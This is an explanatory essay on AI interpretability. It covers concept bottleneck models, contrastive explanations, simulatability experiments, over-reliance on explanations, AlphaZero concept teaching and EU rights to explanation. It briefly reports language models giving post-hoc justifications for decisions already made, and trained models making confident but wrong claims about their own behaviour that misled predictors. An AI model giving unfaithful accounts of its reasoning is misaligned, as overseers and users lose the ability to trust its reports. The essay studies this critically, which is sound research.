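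Steerling-8B was a poor subject for this test, though. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes it as a base model, meaning it has not been trained to follow instructions. Before any intervention it flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The X-ray model already graded knees well, so correcting its reading of a bone spur fixed one mistake in a sound calculation. Steerling-8B may have had no sound calculation to fix. Basu and colleagues also describe the library as medical, but by Guide Labs' count only 8% of its concepts concern medicine.

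The test therefore shows that a doctor can't correct these models' decisions by adjusting the concepts that look relevant, but not that the sum of concepts is wrong. The prospect of making such corrections is what first made bottlenecks attractive. Repeating the test with a version trained to follow instructions, on a task it does well, would be more informative.

Basu and colleagues also checked for a kind of leakage. They gave the model versions of the physician's cases that described the patient as White, Black or Hispanic, and the activity of hundreds of concepts differed significantly by race. Some of these concepts may be about race or ethnicity, and those should differ. But only 38 of the library's labels are specifically for demographic references, so it would be worth checking the labels of the other concepts that differed.

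### The layers below

The sum of concepts starts at h, which comes from all the layers underneath. Over 90% of Steerling-8B's weights lie outside the concept module, mostly in an ordinary, unreadable transformer. In the florist's case, the sum shows that "irregular income" added 1.8 to the logit of "refused", but not why that concept was active. The model may have compared her monthly earnings. It may equally have learned that florists' incomes are irregular and activated the concept without using hers. In that case, the letter would again give income as the reason for a refusal that was due to her profession.

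The lender could mask her profession and check whether the concept becomes less active. Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so this would be a valid test, though the model might still infer the profession from the rest of the application. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they promise only correct answers to specific questions about inputs, concepts and similar training text, not a model that people can understand as a whole.

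A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raised a related worry, that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, where their contributions are a matter of arithmetic. But the four losses don't prevent the earlier layers from determining a decision first and then activating concepts that suit it, much as a language model can write a justification for an answer it has already produced.

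### Taking the concepts from a trained model

In 2026, researchers at MIT reversed the order with a method that extracts concepts from an already trained model. Nobody has to list the concepts beforehand or label a trillion tokens, and the method can find distinctions that the model uses but no expert would have thought to include. The disadvantage is that people must name the concepts afterward, with the same risk of error as in naming the features of a sparse autoencoder or Steerling-8B's 101,000 unnamed concepts.

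Extraction also doesn't reliably find the concepts a profession already uses. Koh and colleagues tested this by training probes to read their bird attributes from an ordinary network. The probes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. On the X-rays, the correlation with the radiologists' values was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck. Even an accurate probe wouldn't have let a radiologist change only the network's assessment of a bone spur.

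For knee images, a list of concepts made in advance seems clearly better, because radiologists agree on what to look for and have already recorded it. For a task without such a list, extraction may be the only practical choice. The lender has reason to consider both. It could build a bottleneck from the reasons it may lawfully give for a refusal, but extracting concepts from its existing network might reveal that the network had been using something else.

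## Whether people understand and can use the explanations

Whether an explanation is useful depends on who reads it and what that person has to decide. Even if the lender knows which concepts led its network to refuse the florist, and everything in its letter to her is true, she may be unable to act on it.

A developer wants to find a fault in the model, and a rough hint is enough because she can test it with experiments. A doctor has to decide whether to rely on the model's diagnosis of a patient. He needs to notice when the model is wrong, and he usually can't experiment. The florist wants to know what she could change or object to. A scientist studying a model that outperforms people wants to learn something she can use without the model.

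### Why this outcome and not another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Tim Miller, 2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. According to Miller, people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, the foil may be that she left it closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door. A hot room explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened the door rather than the window.

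The florist's question also has several foils. Under the additive model, her total was 0.1, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is above 0. Suppose her sister has the same debts and an equally old account but four months of savings, and her neighbour has the same savings and account age as the florist but debts of only 40% of his income. Both have totals of −0.4, so the lender accepts them. The florist's savings explain why it refused her and not her sister, and her debts explain why it refused her and not her neighbour.

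*Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and two colleagues, points out that contrastive questions are often easier to answer because the answer needs to give only the difference between two cases, not every cause of the event. This helps with deep networks, where nobody can list every cause. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also recommends contrastive explanations, though it mentions the philosopher Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can already deal with contrasts.

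For the florist, that dispute matters much less than the fact that one foil can have several correct answers. The lender would have accepted her with either a third month of savings or debts of 48% of her income. Rudin's objection applies here because the easier change differs from person to person.

Many explanation methods have no foil, meaning an alternative outcome to compare with the prediction. A heatmap for "pneumonia" shows what raised the score for pneumonia, but the doctor may have expected bronchitis and want to know why the model scored pneumonia higher. A program can instead compute the attribution for the difference between the two logits, if someone asks the doctor which diagnosis he expected.

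### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands why a model refused the florist should be able to predict how it will treat other applicants. Simulatability tests measure this ability. In forward simulation, people study explained examples and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

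*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the counterfactual test in two phases. Let x be the original input, y the model's output, e the explanation and x′ the altered input. The predictor P first guesses without the explanation and then with it:

first guess = P(x, y, x′)

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

The effect of the explanation is the change in the share of correct guesses. Without the first phase, a high score could mean that the model was easy to predict.

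Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The explained examples had to differ from the test inputs because some explanations reveal the network's output. LIME explanations, for example, include the output that LIME's linear model predicts. Hase and Bansal also made sure that the network was wrong on half of the test inputs,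 so that students couldn't succeed by working out the right answer themselves.

They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, and the model very likely produces the same output for any input that satisfies it. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that reverses the output. The composite combines all of these. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from baselines of 63% to 71%. The first two columns split the students' 2,166 responses by subject, and the last two split them by type of test.

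| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on incomes and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one such result by chance, so even these two are uncertain. The study was also too small to rule out real benefits elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on incomes runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the others are about as wide.

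The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated in both subjects but produced no clear improvement. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. So asking people may not reveal whether an explanation helped them.

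One of the failures shows why a true explanation may not help with prediction. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was only the word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave students no information about the new sentence. To predict the new rating, they needed to know which words the positive rating depended on, but the explanation only gave them a word that was enough to produce it.

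Simulatability doesn't establish faithfulness either. If the lender's network refuses applicants because their income is irregular, and most florists have irregular incomes, the false explanation "it refuses florists" will still help people predict its decisions.

### Predicting language models

Researchers have since applied these tests to explanations that language models write about themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave people some of GPT-4's explanations, including chains of thought and justifications written after the answer. It told them to predict the "robot's" answer, not give their own. This distinction matters more with a language model than with Hase and Bansal's networks, because a modern model is usually right on easy questions. Someone who knows the answer can therefore predict the model's response without understanding the model,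 which leaves little room for the explanation to help.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test to longer generated texts and found that explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on those that require knowledge.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, but with language models as the predictors. The five predictors ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Each read a model's transcript, with or without the model's own explanation, then judged claims about what the model would do if the prompt changed. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B didn't improve the predictions.

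After models were trained to give better explanations, their explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones. The trained models' confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour were often wrong. A strong predictor can already infer a lot from the transcript, so believing a false claim hurts its predictions more. We can't tell from this whether people would behave more like the weak predictors or the strong ones. A specialist who knows a model's behaviour well might be better off ignoring its explanations, while a newcomer might benefit from them.

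### Accepting wrong advice

A doctor doesn't need to predict what the model will say, because he can see it. He needs to know when to disagree.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues published an experiment in which people judged reviews of beer and books and answered questions from the law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve their joint performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

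A made-up example shows why this can look like success. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a doctor accepts 70% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. He gets 62 questions right, by accepting 56 correct answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If explanations lead him to accept 80% of both right and wrong answers, he gets 68 right. He is no better at spotting the model's mistakes, though a hospital could easily conclude that the explanations improved his judgment. He would get 80 right by accepting every answer unread. Evaluators therefore need to report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

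HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim, Ruth Fong and colleagues, similarly found that explanations of image classifications led people to trust even wrong predictions, and didn't help them enough in telling right predictions from wrong ones. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the explanations came from four methods, including GradCAM heatmaps and the network from Rudin's group that compares parts of birds. People also often disagreed with the prototype networks about which parts of two images were similar. Making a network interpretable by design therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance, since a true account of how a model reached a wrong diagnosis can still persuade a doctor.

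In 2025 Sunnie Kim and another group of colleagues tested this with a language model that helped 308 people answer factual questions. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both help people check the answer itself, which is what a doctor has to judge. A description of the model's computation helps him only if he also knows which kinds of computation tend to produce wrong answers.

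### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The explanations so far have used concepts that people already have. Been Kim had hoped that people could ask AlphaGo about its strange 37th move and learn from the answer. She and her colleagues later tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best chess players (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

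Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones it had rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that distinguished them. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation, they minimised

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

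Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, which should make the concept simpler. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the search has to require some positive difference. The positions were chosen because two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, which made them more likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

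Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

1. They checked whether a concept was teachable. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Having to find a student that knew chess but not the concept eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
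2. They checked whether a concept was new. They tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games, and then from those on games between human grandmasters. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

Of every 1,000 candidates, only about 17 would survive both filters.

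Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each was given a different three or four, with no overlap. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
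|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play and two afterward.

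Overall, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

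It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may only have encouraged players to look for strange moves. They could have tested this by giving other grandmasters a lesson with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did make this comparison for the student network, which learned much less from random positions. Nearly half of the players' total gain also came from the one who had solved nothing at first. The results do suggest that experts can learn from a model's play without a description in words, but these players were world champions, and most people who receive explanations have much less expertise.

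### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues found their concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts, so people will need new words for the machines' concepts. If researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. A good word also leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations, unlike a complete list of circuits.

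Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough. But they point out that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find conversation difficult, and could hardly form words like "houseboat". This is a reasonable argument for new words when people need a concept often. The florist's lender probably doesn't need one, since "irregular income" will do.

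To show that new words can work, Hewitt and colleagues added some to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers. They left the rest of the model unchanged and trained only the new word's numbers E:

minimise over E the average of L(x, y₊, y₋)

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the rejected one, and the loss L is low when the model favours y₊. Prompts without the new word get the same response as before.

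Researchers trained a new word to express a human idea, variety, to the language model Gemma. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including the right one. Ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. Adding the word made Gemma's guesses much more varied. Another new word made it write long responses of a requested length, which it had failed to do every time before.

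The more relevant experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma wrote several responses to each of many instructions and scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a new word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma then gave its responses an average score of 3.8 when the prompt asked for an "extremely good_M" response and 3.2 when it asked for an "extremely not good_M" one. When asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give unsafe recipes. The training prompts hadn't included "not", so Gemma correctly combined the new word with one it already knew.

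Someone could use the word good_M for years without knowing what it means. She could ask for good_M recipes and like them, knowing only that Gemma tended to score such recipes highly. Hewitt and colleagues concede that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request that the model then fulfils. A button that sent the same request would also meet that standard, although people couldn't combine it with other words in a sentence.

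Simulatability is a stricter test. After reading enough good_M responses, a person would try to predict which of two new ones Gemma would score higher. If she predicted better than someone who had read the same responses with no word attached, the word would have helped her understand the model. The published experiments measure only how Gemma uses its new words, so they don't show what people learn from them.

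*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks the model to explain a new word, for example by listing synonyms. The model could make up its explanation, so the researchers replace the new word in a prompt with the model's description and check whether it produces the same behaviour. This is a useful test of whether the description works on the model, but people may still not understand it. The paper reports "machine-only synonyms", which affect a model in the same way as the new word but seem to people to be unrelated to it.

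### Legal rights to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient (SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025)). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court held that the agency hadn't provided it. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already ruled, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

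The Court of Justice ruled on the Austrian case in February 2025. The explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency must describe its procedure and principles so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. If the agency thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

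The court accepted that it may be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a contrastive explanation. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't understand it.

The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be truthful about the data and the procedure, but not to describe the computation inside a network faithfully. A letter that gave the florist's income as the reason when her profession had decided the case would not meet this requirement, however clearly it was written. A letter that correctly said she would have passed with a third month of savings might satisfy a court, even if it left out that florists need more savings than dentists. She would then know how to get the loan, but not that she had grounds for a complaint.

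Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit scoring, when a decision that relies on them has legal or similarly serious effects. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 doesn't require an account of the model's computation or set a test of the explanation's faithfulness. A lender could probably comply by truthfully stating that a model scored the application, that a loan officer followed the score, and which factors counted most.

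It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, it has applied since 2 August 2026, when the provisions that the Omnibus did not change took effect (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

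However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to any system before December 2027. Until a court settles this, someone in the EU who is refused a loan based on an automated score would do better to rely on the GDPR.
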